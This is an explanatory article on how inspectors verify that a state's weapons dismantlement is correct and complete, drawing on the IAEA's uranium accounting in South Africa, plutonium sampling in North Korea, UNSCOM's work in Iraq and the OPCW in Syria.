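# Verifying that weapons dismantlement is complete

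## What inspectors must show when they say nothing is hidden

Disarmament verification means checking a state's claim that it has given up a weapons programme. The state makes a declaration, a formal statement of the weapons, materials, sites and activities it has or had. Inspectors, usually from an international body, compare the declaration with what they find. They have to establish that the declared items are gone and that the declaration was complete, which is the harder task.

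Syria, for example, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical arms, in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Other states destroyed all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014. Yet in May 2026 inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The OPCW's monthly report *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records both the destruction and the discovery, and concludes that after 12 years of checking, the declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete".

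### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if the things it lists are as the state described them, and complete if it lists everything it should. The destruction of Syria's declared chemicals was relevant only to whether its declaration was correct.

The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations from the US government laboratory PNNL, agency veterans recall settling on the terms in the office of Hans Blix, then the director general. They debated whether correctness already implied completeness and decided to keep the two separate. Correctness meant that a state had what it said it had, and completeness meant that it also had no undeclared material or activities.

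For about twenty years the IAEA checked little beyond the correctness of states' declarations. Its inspectors verified declared material plant by plant and did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in the country. Then in 1991 they uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, where they had been inspecting the declared plants all along. The agency's Board of Governors concluded that its existing agreements already gave it the right and the duty to check completeness. Some governments have since disputed that reading, but the drafting history supports it. When IAEA members negotiated the model agreement, one proposed confining inspection to material that the state had reported, and the drafters rejected the proposal.

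Completeness is harder to verify than correctness because it concerns everywhere that is not on the declared list. An inspector checking correctness goes to the listed building, counts the drums, and weighs or samples them, and she is finished when she has checked everything on the list. A single undeclared bomb would disprove completeness, but no single observation can prove it, because however many buildings inspectors find empty, another could still hold weapons. Inspectors therefore have to argue indirectly that a hidden stock would have left traces in ledgers, purchases, soil or people's memories, and that they looked for such traces with adequate means and found none. The strength of this conclusion depends on how good the search was.

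The IAEA words its findings accordingly. An IAEA (2025) report on Iran uses the phrase "no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities", which leaves open the possibility that some exist undetected. Often the agency cannot conclude even that much. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard inspection agreement, and an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities for 75 of them. For 61 it could draw that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. An EU statement to the agency's Board in 2026 gave the corresponding numbers as 75 and 63.

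Correctness can also be hard to verify. Suppose a state says that it destroyed a batch of shells years ago with no inspector present. The shells are on the list, so the claim falls under correctness, but inspectors have nothing to count. If they cannot confirm the destruction, the shells may still exist, which puts completeness in doubt too.

### What each body could demand, and who judged

How far inspectors can look beyond the list depends on their mandate.

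The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the state must report all such material and its nuclear facilities. Inspectors routinely visit agreed points in declared plants. While they check the initial report, they may also go to any other location where that report, or a related inspection, indicates that material is present. If the state's information proves inadequate, the agency can call for a special inspection with wider access, but it hardly ever does. Kelley (2023), a former inspector, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the agency has forfeited this right by not using it for some fifty years, with minor exceptions in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. The director general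 reports to the Board of Governors, a group of member states, which can find that the agency is unable to verify that no material has gone to weapons and can refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

Iraq had lost a war, and inspectors there had far greater powers. In resolution 687 of April 1991, the Security Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and required it to let them be destroyed, removed or rendered harmless under international supervision. The resolution created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and left nuclear matters to the IAEA. UNSCOM could inspect the sites Iraq declared and any others UNSCOM designated. Four months later, in resolution 707, the Council demanded a "full, final and complete" disclosure. In December 1999 it replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection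 Commission (UNMOVIC). In resolution 1441 of November 2002, it demanded a new declaration within 30 days and gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private, outside the country if necessary. The Council judged Iraq's compliance throughout. Under resolution 687, the ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had done everything the disarmament clauses required.

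The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to declare its chemical weapons and production facilities within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force for it, and then to destroy them while the OPCW's Technical Secretariat verifies. The state writes the declaration, even when inspectors know of items missing from it. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* that Syria added 42 aerial bombs to its declaration after the May find and that the OPCW verified their destruction in August. In Syria's case, the OPCW's Executive Council went beyond the ordinary rules in September 2013 and told the Secretariat to inspect any further site that another member identified as part of the programme, unless the director-general thought it unwarranted. Judgement lies with the Executive Council and the Conference of the States Parties,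 in which all members sit. The Secretariat's monthly reports on Syria also go to the Security Council.

Not all inspections are compelled by the Security Council. South Africa invited the IAEA to verify what had happened to its bombs, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without a Security Council resolution. Kelley, who took part in the weapons inspections in both countries and in Iraq, warns against treating any of the three as a template, because their mandates, field conditions and international support differed widely.

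In all these arrangements, inspectors report and governments decide, and governments weigh more than the evidence. The OPCW's Conference suspended several of Syria's rights in 2021 and tied their return to measures that included resolving every open question about its declaration. In November 2025, with a new government in Damascus, the Conference let the Executive Council decide whether to restore them in light of "any progress made". Syria regained its rights on 9 July 2026, Arab News reported, although in May the OPCW had still counted 19 of the 26 outstanding issues as unresolved.

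### The material balance

The basic instrument for testing completeness is the material balance, an account that sets what a state produced or acquired against what it used, lost, destroyed or still has. Whatever the evidence does not explain is unaccounted for:

unaccounted for = (produced + acquired) − (used + lost + destroyed + remaining)

In an invented example, a state made 9,000 chemical shells and imported 1,000. It can show that it fired 6,000, lost 200 in a depot fire and destroyed 3,000, and inspectors count 500 in its stores. That explains 9,700 shells, so 300 are unaccounted for. They may be in a bunker. A retreating unit may also have fired them without logging it, or the factory may have overstated its output to meet a quota, in which case they never existed. Nuclear accountants use a narrower form of the same idea, called "material unaccounted for". The European Nuclear Society's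 *Material unaccounted for* defines it as the difference between the real inventory and the stock in the account books.

Every figure in the account carries an error, and in a large programme even a small percentage error can amount to a large quantity. One per cent of the 1,300 tonnes that Syria declared is 13 tonnes. Inspectors cannot determine from the figures alone whether a discrepancy of that size comes from careless weighing or is a militarily useful reserve.

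A balance that closes exactly does not prove that the state declared everything. If the state left a second production line out of its declaration, the production and stock figures would both be too low by the same amount, and the residue would still be zero. Inspectors therefore have to check the production figure against evidence the state did not select, such as how much raw material it bought or how much waste the plant left behind.

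### Two ways to be wrong

Inspectors can wrongly conclude that something is hidden, which is a false alarm, or that nothing is, which is a missed cache.

Iraq shows how much harm a false alarm can do. According to Kelley, the IAEA had thoroughly documented by 2003 that Iraq had no nuclear programme of any kind, and Iraq was cooperating extensively in a futile attempt to put off an invasion. The false alarm about a nuclear programme came from governments that believed or asserted that one existed, not from the inspectors. One lesson Kelley draws is that others may refuse to accept a successful denuclearisation. Less severely, a false alarm also keeps sanctions in place and shows other states considering disarmament that honesty brought no benefit.

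If inspectors miss a cache, the weapons remain available to whoever finds them first. Sabrina Dallafior, head of the OPCW, said in Damascus in October 2026 that the most urgent task was to assess the sites of most concern for proliferation, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. Closing a case too early is also hard to undo, because inspectors who go home usually give up their powers of access. Kelley warns that rights under a mandate "are hard to recover if they are given away".

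With a fixed body of evidence, inspectors who lower the risk of missing hidden weapons raise the risk of refusing to clear a party that has disarmed. They will never clear anyone if they treat every unexplained discrepancy as a hidden weapon, because no army keeps perfect records, especially in wartime. But if they accept every plausible excuse, they will eventually accept a false one. Better evidence can reduce both risks at once, though someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough, based on which mistake would be worse.

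### The kinds of evidence

Records come first because they cover years when no inspector was present. Production logs, accounting ledgers and transport papers can supply most of the terms in a material balance, but a state can forge or burn them. Inspectors have some defence against forgery. Specialists can date ink and paper, and a veteran in PNNL's conversations thought that the clerks' personal habits, visible over years of entries, would be nearly impossible to fake. Inspectors can do little about burned records, and an honest state that has destroyed its archive may no longer be able to prove that it is hiding nothing.

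Physical remains include munition fragments, serial numbers on surviving parts, stripped buildings and heaps of waste. These are hard to dispute but seldom show how much there was in total. Samples of soil, residue or the contents of a drum can identify a substance long after the event. In Syria, the OPCW sampled decayed, buried barrels and found a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product. Such a finding shows that an agent was present at a site, but finding nothing in one building reveals little about the next.

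Interviews help inspectors decide where to look. Scientists, drivers and guards remember things that nobody wrote down, but they also forget, and some are afraid or have something to hide, which is why privacy mattered so much in the Iraq mandate. Procurement data (orders, invoices, bank transfers) is particularly useful for foreign purchases because the supplier keeps its own records, which the inspected state cannot edit. Satellite imagery can cover a whole country and show construction, traffic and sometimes heat, but it cannot show what is inside a building.

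Intelligence from other governments can direct inspectors to a place they would never have picked. But it is the evidence they are least able to check, and it often comes from a state with an interest in the result. Even good intelligence is incomplete. Kelley recalls that Western agencies had a clear view of Libya's dealings with the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold enrichment technology, but that the discovery of bomb drawings in Libya surprised them all.

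No single piece of this evidence proves that dismantlement is complete. The evidence becomes persuasive when sources that the state could not have coordinated agree, such as when a factory log matches a foreign supplier's invoices and the residue in a waste pit.

The state's behaviour also counts, though it is harder to weigh. The veterans in PNNL's conversations said that the more open a state was, the more willing they were to accept remaining gaps. That is reasonable up to a point, since a state that admits inspectors anywhere at short notice risks exposure if it is hiding something. But a government can be sincerely open and still not know what its predecessor hid, as in Syria since 2024. Obstruction is also weak evidence of guilt. Iraq was highly uncooperative in the 1990s, even though its nuclear programme had ended early in that decade.

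### The order of the work

Kelley divides denuclearisation into three phases: making the weapons safe, removing the nuclear material, and verifying that the declarations are correct and complete. The last phase takes longest and follows a rough order. Inspectors start by rebuilding the production history, because they can't account for all the material without knowing how much the state made; South Africa's enriched uranium is the best-known case. They then check claims of destruction, which in Iraq meant excavating weapons that the state had blown up without inspectors present. They ask the government about the remaining gaps, and it may respond by repeatedly amending its declaration, as Syria's did. They also search for undeclared sites. Some banned products can be detected without a declaration. For example, gases controlled under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the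 ozone layer, show up in the atmosphere whether or not anyone reports making them. Eventually the search has to stop, and someone has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. A promise to give up an AI capability would raise the same questions about chips, data centres and files that anyone can copy, but inspectors would have far less experience to draw on.

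## Rebuilding the production history: South Africa's enriched uranium

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. Its engineers had finished dismantling six bombs, in secret, only around the end of June. The last of the bombs' uranium went back to the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the state company that had enriched it, during the night of 5 September. Ten days later the government signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These dates come from Stumpf (1995), who headed the AEC and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling.

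Other governments had suspected a weapons programme for years. Four days after the signing, the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states, passed a resolution asking the agency to check "the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations and material" (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, *Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica*).

On 30 October South Africa handed over its initial report, which listed hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium and did not mention bombs. Stumpf argues that South Africa did not have to mention them. In his view, the treaty applies only from the date of accession onward, and the General Conference had asked about materials and facilities, not about projects that had already ended.

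The team that the director general appointed that November therefore began with a safe full of uranium ingots and no official explanation of their purpose. The inspectors could weigh and sample the ingots, but to check that nothing was missing, they had to work out how much uranium South Africa had enriched since the 1970s and see whether the declared stock and the uranium used in reactor fuel added up to that total.

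### The uranium-235 balance

Natural uranium is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in a simple bomb. An enrichment plant takes in uranium as a gas and splits it into a small product stream with more uranium-235 and a large waste stream, the tails, with less. Uranium with 20 per cent or more uranium-235 is called highly enriched uranium, or HEU. All of South Africa's HEU came from one pilot plant near Pretoria, the Y-plant, which began producing it in January 1978 and stopped in November 1989.

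Enrichment moves uranium-235 around without creating or destroying it, so the amount in the feed must equal the amount in the two streams that come out:

feed × its assay = product × its assay + tails × their assay

The assay is the proportion of uranium-235. Uranium that leaks or sticks to the pipes has to be counted along with the product and the tails. If inspectors know the feed and the tails well, they can calculate how much uranium-235 the product should contain, even if the state is hiding part of the product.

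In practice the tails cause most of the difficulty, because there are so many tonnes of them. Suppose a plant takes in 100,460 kg of natural uranium, which contains 714 kg of uranium-235. It discharges 100 tonnes of tails at a recorded assay of 0.30 per cent, or 300 kg of uranium-235, so the remaining 414 kg should be in the product. If the true assay is 0.31 per cent, the tails contain 310 kg and the product only 404 kg, and inspectors who rely on the recorded assay will wrongly think that 10 kg is missing. If the true assay is 0.29 per cent, the product contains 424 kg, and a state that declares 414 kg can keep 10 kg without creating a discrepancy in the account.

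An error of one hundredth of a percentage point thus makes the calculated amount of uranium-235 too high or too low by 10 kg. The IAEA compares such amounts with the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be excluded. For uranium-235 in HEU, this is 25 kg, so the error is 0.4 of a significant quantity.

South Africa had several times that tonnage of tails and knew their assay far less well. The plant's managers measured the HEU carefully because it was valuable. They saw little financial value in the tails and had no formal quality-control programme for measuring them, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). Operators had filled the storage cylinders in layers over the years, while the assay varied between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent. Nobody had mixed the contents, so a sample from one layer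 revealed little about the next. Published counts of the cylinders also differ. Stumpf gives "more than 270", while Cochran's *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (1994) gives about 600.

Cochran, who worked at an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, tried to rebuild the account from outside. The AEC had published an average tails assay of 0.456 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. It had not published the quantity of tails, but Cochran learned from other sources that South Africa put it at 370,643 kg. He subtracted about 37 tonnes that the plant would have discharged while starting up, before any product emerged. He then divided the rest according to how many months the plant had spent on bomb material, on fuel for the SAFARI-1 research reactor and on fuel for the Koeberg power station. For the bomb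 material, expressed as if it were all 90 per cent enriched, his account looks like this:

| | Uranium (kg) | Assay | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 295,880 | 0.711% | 2,104 |
| HEU product | 843 | 90% | 758 |
| Tails | 295,038 | 0.456% | 1,345 |

The tails contained nearly twice as much uranium-235 as the product, so a modest relative error in the tails estimate produced a large relative error in the HEU estimate.

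Cochran also needed the amount South Africa had declared, which was secret. He inferred it from a remark by the AEC that the uncertainty in the calculation, 526 kg of uranium-235 at two standard deviations, was over five times the "actual discrepancy". The discrepancy was therefore below 105 kg, and he guessed that it was above 88 kg, since the AEC would otherwise have said six times. He also assumed that the declared stock was smaller than the calculated one, since nobody would have worried about a surplus. On this reasoning, South Africa had declared about 662 kg of uranium-235 and roughly 100 kg was unaccounted for. That is four significant quantities, or enough for about two bombs of South Africa's design, which used a lot of uranium.

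The gap is poor evidence of a hidden stock. If the average assay of the tails were about 0.03 percentage points higher than the AEC's figure, all of the missing uranium-235 would be in the tails, and the AEC's own error estimate was more than twice that. But the balance also gave little assurance that there was no hidden stock, because its uncertainty of 526 kg is 21 significant quantities. The calculation would have looked much the same if South Africa had kept back the cores of several bombs. Cochran pointed out that measuring the tails more carefully could just as easily widen the gap as close it. On these figures, at least, the IAEA could not have determined from the uranium balance alone whether South Africa had kept any material back.

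### What fifteen years of records could settle

The AEC at first offered the operating records of the Y-plant. The IAEA team thought these insufficient and obtained much more, including the accounting records, the plant's electricity consumption, the history of uranium imports, and the records of a second, larger enrichment plant, the Z-plant, which made low-enriched fuel for Koeberg. Safeguards agreements require a state to keep such records for only five years, but the AEC had kept many of them since the mid-1970s.

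South Africa would not let the originals leave the country, but it allowed the team to take samples for the ink dating. Team members recall in PNNL's conversations that agencies from several countries, including the FBI, dated the samples independently and got the same answers. The inspectors then recalculated 15 years of operations with hand calculators.

The team wanted an estimate of production that did not depend on the tails. An enrichment plant has many stages in a chain, and its output depends on how many stages are running, for how long and under what conditions. The team compared the electricity data with the records of which stages were available, the operating settings, and the registers of feed and product. All of these agreed with one another and with the declared output. To hide a few bombs' worth of uranium in the records, someone would have had to alter all of them consistently.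 The electricity data went back only to 1980, so they could not be used to check the plant's earliest HEU, produced in 1978 and 1979.

The inspectors sampled the large body of records at random and closely studied the several periods when production had risen or fallen. In August 1979 the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen that carried it through the plant, and HEU production stopped for almost two years. For six months in 1986 the plant made low-enriched fuel. In each case the team had to decide whether the plant had produced as little HEU as the AEC claimed.

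South Africa could also have made more HEU than its natural uranium allowed if it had fed the plant with imported low-enriched uranium. It had imported some in 1981, outside safeguards. The team analysed samples and found no evidence that any of it had gone into the enrichment plants. But the AEC withheld the shipping documents to protect its foreign suppliers, so the inspectors had to take the quantities from South Africa's own records.

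Each year the AEC had calculated its own material unaccounted for, mainly for financial audits, and it gave the team the results. These figures were of little use because managers had been unwilling to interrupt production to drain the condensers and had lacked instruments to measure the uranium still inside the equipment. The team left them out of its evaluation.

In September 1992 the IAEA reported an "apparent discrepancy" in the uranium-235 balance of each enrichment plant and suggested that the accounting system might be the cause. It considered the declared amounts consistent with the historical records, given the quality of the bookkeeping. Its team "found no evidence that the inventory of nuclear material" in the initial report was incomplete.

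Members of the team made four more visits over the following year to work on the discrepancy. They re-examined particular periods of operation and shutdown with AEC staff, who also gave them technical reports on chemical losses specific to the plant's gas mixture and construction materials. Uranium that reacts with the equipment enters as feed but never comes out as product or tails, so an honest operator can appear to be short. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) records a "substantial reduction" in the Y-plant's discrepancy. Allowing for the usual uncertainties in old data, the agency thought it "reasonable to conclude" that the balance was "consistent with the uranium feed". It drew the same conclusion from its separate estimate of what the plant could have produced, which matched the HEU that South Africa had declared. The Z-plant's discrepancy had a lower priority and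 remained unresolved.

The IAEA did not publish the size of the original discrepancy or the reduced one, and nobody outside the agency can repeat its calculation. The explanations that reduced the discrepancy came from the AEC, which had an interest in the result. The estimate of production capacity is better evidence, because the team could build it from several sets of records that would have been hard to falsify together, but the IAEA gave no figure for its error.

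### Six bombs and part of a seventh

While examining the uranium in 1992, the team also visited a former weapons programme site. Acting on information it had received, it had asked to see Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari desert. There it found a corrugated metal building about 20 metres wide with a large concrete ramp on the floor. Officials said the air force used the building for storage and as a workshop. The inspectors took environmental samples and reported no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives there.

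The finding was correct, since no test had taken place. But Vastrap was South Africa's nuclear test site, with two shafts deep enough for underground explosions. According to Stumpf, workers built a corrugated iron shed over one of the shafts in 1987, and this was presumably the building the inspectors saw. At Pelindaba, the AEC's research centre, the team visited the disused Building 5000, which the AEC described as a former general-purpose laboratory for reactor experiments. Cochran writes that early bombs were probably made there.

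President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the programme on 24 March 1993 and invited the IAEA to inspect its remains. In PNNL's conversations, Demetrius Perricos, who led the weapons inspections, remembers being relieved, because South Africa had far more HEU than the SAFARI-1 reactor could have needed and, without the announcement, the agency would have had to raise the matter itself. Two team members were already in South Africa and visited the main sites the next day. Larger groups came in late April, June and August.

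The inspectors arrived after most of the evidence was gone. On 17 March, De Klerk had ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they finished on 23 March, the day before his speech. South Africa had completed six bombs, one of them intended only for an underground demonstration, and had made the uranium core and some other parts for a seventh. By the April visit, workers had long since melted all seven cores into ingots, and they had cut up, melted or blown up most of the sensitive parts.

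The inspectors started with the uranium because records of its movements had survived. They audited the transfers of HEU between the AEC and Armscor, the state arms company that had built most of the bombs, and compared Armscor's dismantling records with the AEC's accounts. They concluded that all the HEU the AEC had supplied to Armscor had been returned and was under safeguards when the agreement took effect.

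To account for the rest of each bomb, the team used the records and parts that Armscor still had. These were "build-history" log books that recorded the parts in each completed weapon, brief handwritten lists of what staff had dismantled, and some damaged components. The team compared the log books with the lists and checked the identification numbers on the surviving components against both. It also used official documents and interviews with the programme's principal staff to establish when each bomb was finished. Stumpf says that Armscor produced less than one bomb a year, as fast as the enrichment plant could supply uranium, so an extra bomb would have shown up as extra HEU.

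Nobody had recorded the dismantling of the demonstration bomb's parts or of the experimental models. There were also no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in the experiments, because the engineers had regarded it as ordinary metal.

Few people could do this work. The IAEA has no weapons designers on its regular staff, and its statute and the treaty restrict the spread of bomb designs. Kelley (2020) recounts in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* that the agency happened to employ one engineer with an American weapons clearance, Kelley himself. Many of the records were in Afrikaans. Perricos and a Norwegian colleague who could follow the language spent about four days cross-checking papers in a vault. By Kelley's count, the weapons inquiry took about 30 person-days in the field, compared with hundreds for the uranium.

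In September 1993 the IAEA reported that its findings on records, facilities, components and HEU production were "consistent with the declared scope of the nuclear weapons programme". It had found "no indication to suggest that there remain any sensitive components" that South Africa had not destroyed or turned to other uses, and it had no information suggesting undeclared facilities. That July, inspectors had watched workers fill the Vastrap shafts with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete.

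These conclusions all depend on the production history. If the Y-plant made only the HEU that South Africa declared, there would have been no uranium for a set of bomb parts that was not melted down. But if the plant made more, matching serial numbers would not show where the extra uranium went.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea submitted its initial report in May 1992, and the inquiry into it had the opposite result from South Africa's. North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, obtaining about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor. To extract it, a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates out the plutonium, leaving highly radioactive waste.

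IAEA inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste and wiped dust from surfaces in the plant. Fresh plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the declared plutonium, so the two had not come from the same batch of fuel. North Korea must have separated some plutonium that it had not declared.

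The inspectors could not tell from the isotopes whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. To find out, they needed to sample two suspected waste sites that North Korea had not declared. North Korea insisted that the sites were military and unconnected with its nuclear programme. The IAEA called for a special inspection in February 1993, and on 12 March, twelve days before de Klerk's speech, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

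In South Africa, the physical measurements were too imprecise to confirm or refute the declaration, and the team relied on documents and on people willing to explain them. In North Korea, a few smears of dust were enough to refute that country's declaration. The ratio of two isotopes in a sample does not depend on how much material the inspectors have seen or how well the state kept its records. Isotope ratios are much better at exposing a false history than at measuring how much material is missing, and inspectors still needed access to measure that. Environmental sampling played almost no part in the South African inquiry, according to Kelley. It produced one surprise, a trace of HEU at a firing site, which inspectors attributed to contamination from a workshop that had handled both HEU and natural uranium.

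### Nuclear archaeology

In 1993 the American physicist Steve Fetter proposed that inspectors reconstruct past production from the physical traces it leaves in reactors and enrichment plants, an approach he called nuclear archaeology.

Estimating a reactor's past plutonium production from isotope ratios works best on reactors that slow their neutrons with graphite. The graphite blocks usually stay in place throughout a reactor's life and contain traces of elements such as boron. Boron-10 readily absorbs neutrons and boron-11 hardly does, so the ratio between them changes as the reactor runs. For longer exposures, analysts use elements whose isotope ratios change more slowly, such as titanium. They take small samples from several points in the core, calculate how many neutrons passed through it, and then use a computer model of the reactor to calculate how much plutonium it made over its lifetime.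 American researchers tried the method on a British power reactor. With good sampling, the expected error in the total is a few per cent.

If a reactor has made 500 kg of plutonium, even a 3 per cent error amounts to 15 kg, almost twice the 8 kg that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. The method also gives only the total, not the years in which the operators removed fuel or where the plutonium went.

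Enrichment plants are harder to check because they have no permanent part that records their total output. Fetter suggested using the tails. Natural uranium contains a trace of uranium-234, which is lighter than uranium-235 and separates more readily. A plant that enriches to bomb grade therefore leaves a different ratio of the two isotopes in its tails than a plant that makes reactor fuel. Inspectors could use this ratio to check a claim such as South Africa's that the Z-plant had produced only low-enriched uranium. But the share of uranium-234 varies between ores, and operators blur the ratio if they mix tails or feed them back into the plant. The ratio is also a better guide to what kind of product a plant made than to how much. For the Y-plant, which South Africa declared had made HEU, inspectors would still have needed a good measurement of the total uranium-235 in the tails.

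### How far South Africa is a model

Verification specialists often cite South Africa as the best example of a state disarming under inspection, and its cooperation gave the IAEA information and access that no instrument could have supplied. The AEC provided records that it could lawfully have thrown away, and its staff explained unusual entries. The government let inspectors visit arms factories and military land that the safeguards agreement did not cover. Stumpf described the invitation as "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". Kelley writes that South Africa granted every request to visit a site.

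South Africa and the IAEA agreed in advance that the team would not investigate foreign suppliers of material, equipment or expertise, because the disclosures could have led to prosecutions for breaking sanctions. They also agreed that the team would not ask about the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs. Kelley considers both restrictions reasonable and thinks they did not prevent the agency from resolving the case. That is a fair judgment about whether South Africa still had bombs. But Kelley also reports that in 1993 the former bomb factory was making magnets of a size and strength suitable for uranium centrifuges, and that this work may have benefited A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. The team was poorly placed to find out whether it had, because it could not investigate foreign contacts.

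The government had also not been fully candid during the first 16 months of inspections, when its officials gave the IAEA an innocent explanation for the shed at Vastrap. Its list of nuclear material may have been complete throughout, as the IAEA concluded, but its account of the past was incomplete. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the IAEA's September 1992 report mentioned no sign of a weapons programme.

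Some South Africans also doubted the later account. The African National Congress, which would take power in 1994, welcomed the disclosure but was suspicious of it, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. South African History Online reports that some independent researchers still question how much HEU the country made and how much foreign help it had. Sources also disagree about when the weapons programme began. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* cites a 1983 US intelligence report that puts the formal start in 1973. The IAEA and de Klerk give 1974, while Stumpf maintains that the official aim until about 1977 was still peaceful explosions, for purposes such as mining. The start date has little bearing on the uranium, since the Y-plant made no HEU until 1978. Cochran's doubts are more serious because they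 concern material that could still exist.

The IAEA concluded only in 2010, after South Africa had accepted the Additional Protocol, that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. It was still analysing some HEU waste in 2012. Perricos recalls that the thousands of waste drums stood on a hill full of cobras. South Africa still holds HEU, mostly left over from the bombs. Polity's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024) quotes the responsible minister as saying that the level of enrichment is classified. Outsiders therefore still cannot compare the declared stock with an estimate such as Cochran's.

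No one can now recheck the inspectors' work. The team recommended that South Africa keep its remaining weapons records for three months in case of further questions and then destroy them. Perricos describes trucks carrying the papers into the desert for burning. There was a good reason for this, since it kept bomb designs from spreading, but it left the IAEA's own files as the main record. The IAEA had not shared those files with any member government, and it lost most of them. Kelley reports that some turned up in 2008 and that a file clerk destroyed them the following year. His first lesson for future disarmament is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly.

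South Africa's openness also applied only to some of its weapons. American personnel came to destroy much of its missile capability under a bilateral arrangement. Its chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, had no international inspection comparable to the IAEA's. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the OPCW did not exist until 1997, several years after the programme ended. Much of what the public knows about Project Coast comes from the 1998 hearings of South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission.

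## Checking destruction that nobody watched: UNSCOM in Iraq

From April 1991, Security Council resolution 687 required Iraq to let inspectors watch its disarmament, a duty South Africa did not have when it secretly took its bombs apart. Iraq declared only part of its arsenal, and in the summer and autumn of 1991 its crews secretly blew up, melted or dumped much of the rest. The government admitted this only in March 1992. UNSCOM then had to work out how many weapons there had been and whether any were left, using buried fragments, foundry scrap and the word of officials who had already lied to it.

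### What Iraq kept back

*Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation To The UN Security Council* (Butler, 1998) gives the plainest comparison of what Iraq declared and what it held back. Butler, an Australian diplomat, headed UNSCOM from 1997 to 1999.

| Weapons | Declared | Kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Conventional missile warheads | 18 | 83 |
| Special warheads (chemical or biological) | 30 | 45 |
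| Operational launchers | 5 | 9 |
| Non-operational launchers | 5 | 0 |
| Chemical munitions, filled and empty | 38,000 | 46,000 |
| Biological weapons | 0 | all |

Some of these figures are rough. UNSCOM's last full account of its work, which the Security Council circulated as the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), lists 165 conventional warheads and 29,662 chemical and biological munitions that Iraq said it had destroyed on its own. Neither document explains the differences. UNSCOM had accounted for another 16,263 munitions without destroying them, mostly shells that Iraq had converted to ordinary ammunition. Adding these to the 29,662 gives 45,925, so Butler may have counted every munition that UNSCOM's inspectors had not seen destroyed.

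Butler told the Council that Iraq had chosen its methods partly to hide how far its programmes had got. Crews blew up missiles and warheads and buried the pieces in the desert. They melted components in foundries and threw guidance parts into rivers and canals. Before the destruction began, officials set aside the most important missile-making tools and buried them at a site of the Special Republican Guard, the force that protected the regime. Iraq later said its personnel dug up the tools and destroyed them in March 1992, the same month it was telling UNSCOM that the destruction was long over.

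Iraq maintained in a November 1997 letter to the Council that "no written and no visual records were kept" because it had not foreseen having to prove the destruction to anybody (reproduced in part in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2008). This is hard to reconcile with the inventories of destroyed missiles and engine parts that Iraq had given UNSCOM two years earlier.

Iraq also tampered with the remains. In April 1992 it showed inspectors what it said were the wrecks of 45 chemical warheads. They counted 43 nosecones, which seemed close enough to the declared number. Years later Iraq admitted that it had planted about 25 of the nosecones, which had made the count roughly match its false claim. Only 20 of the 45 destroyed warheads had been chemical. The other 25 were biological, and in 1992 Iraq was still denying that it had ever had biological weapons.

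### Misled for four years

Until 1995 UNSCOM based many of its favourable conclusions on Iraq's own statements. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the general who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government blamed him for concealing information and gave UNSCOM boxes of documents from a chicken farm. These and other releases came to more than a million pages. Iraq also admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Seven weeks earlier it had acknowledged making the agents but denied putting them into weapons.

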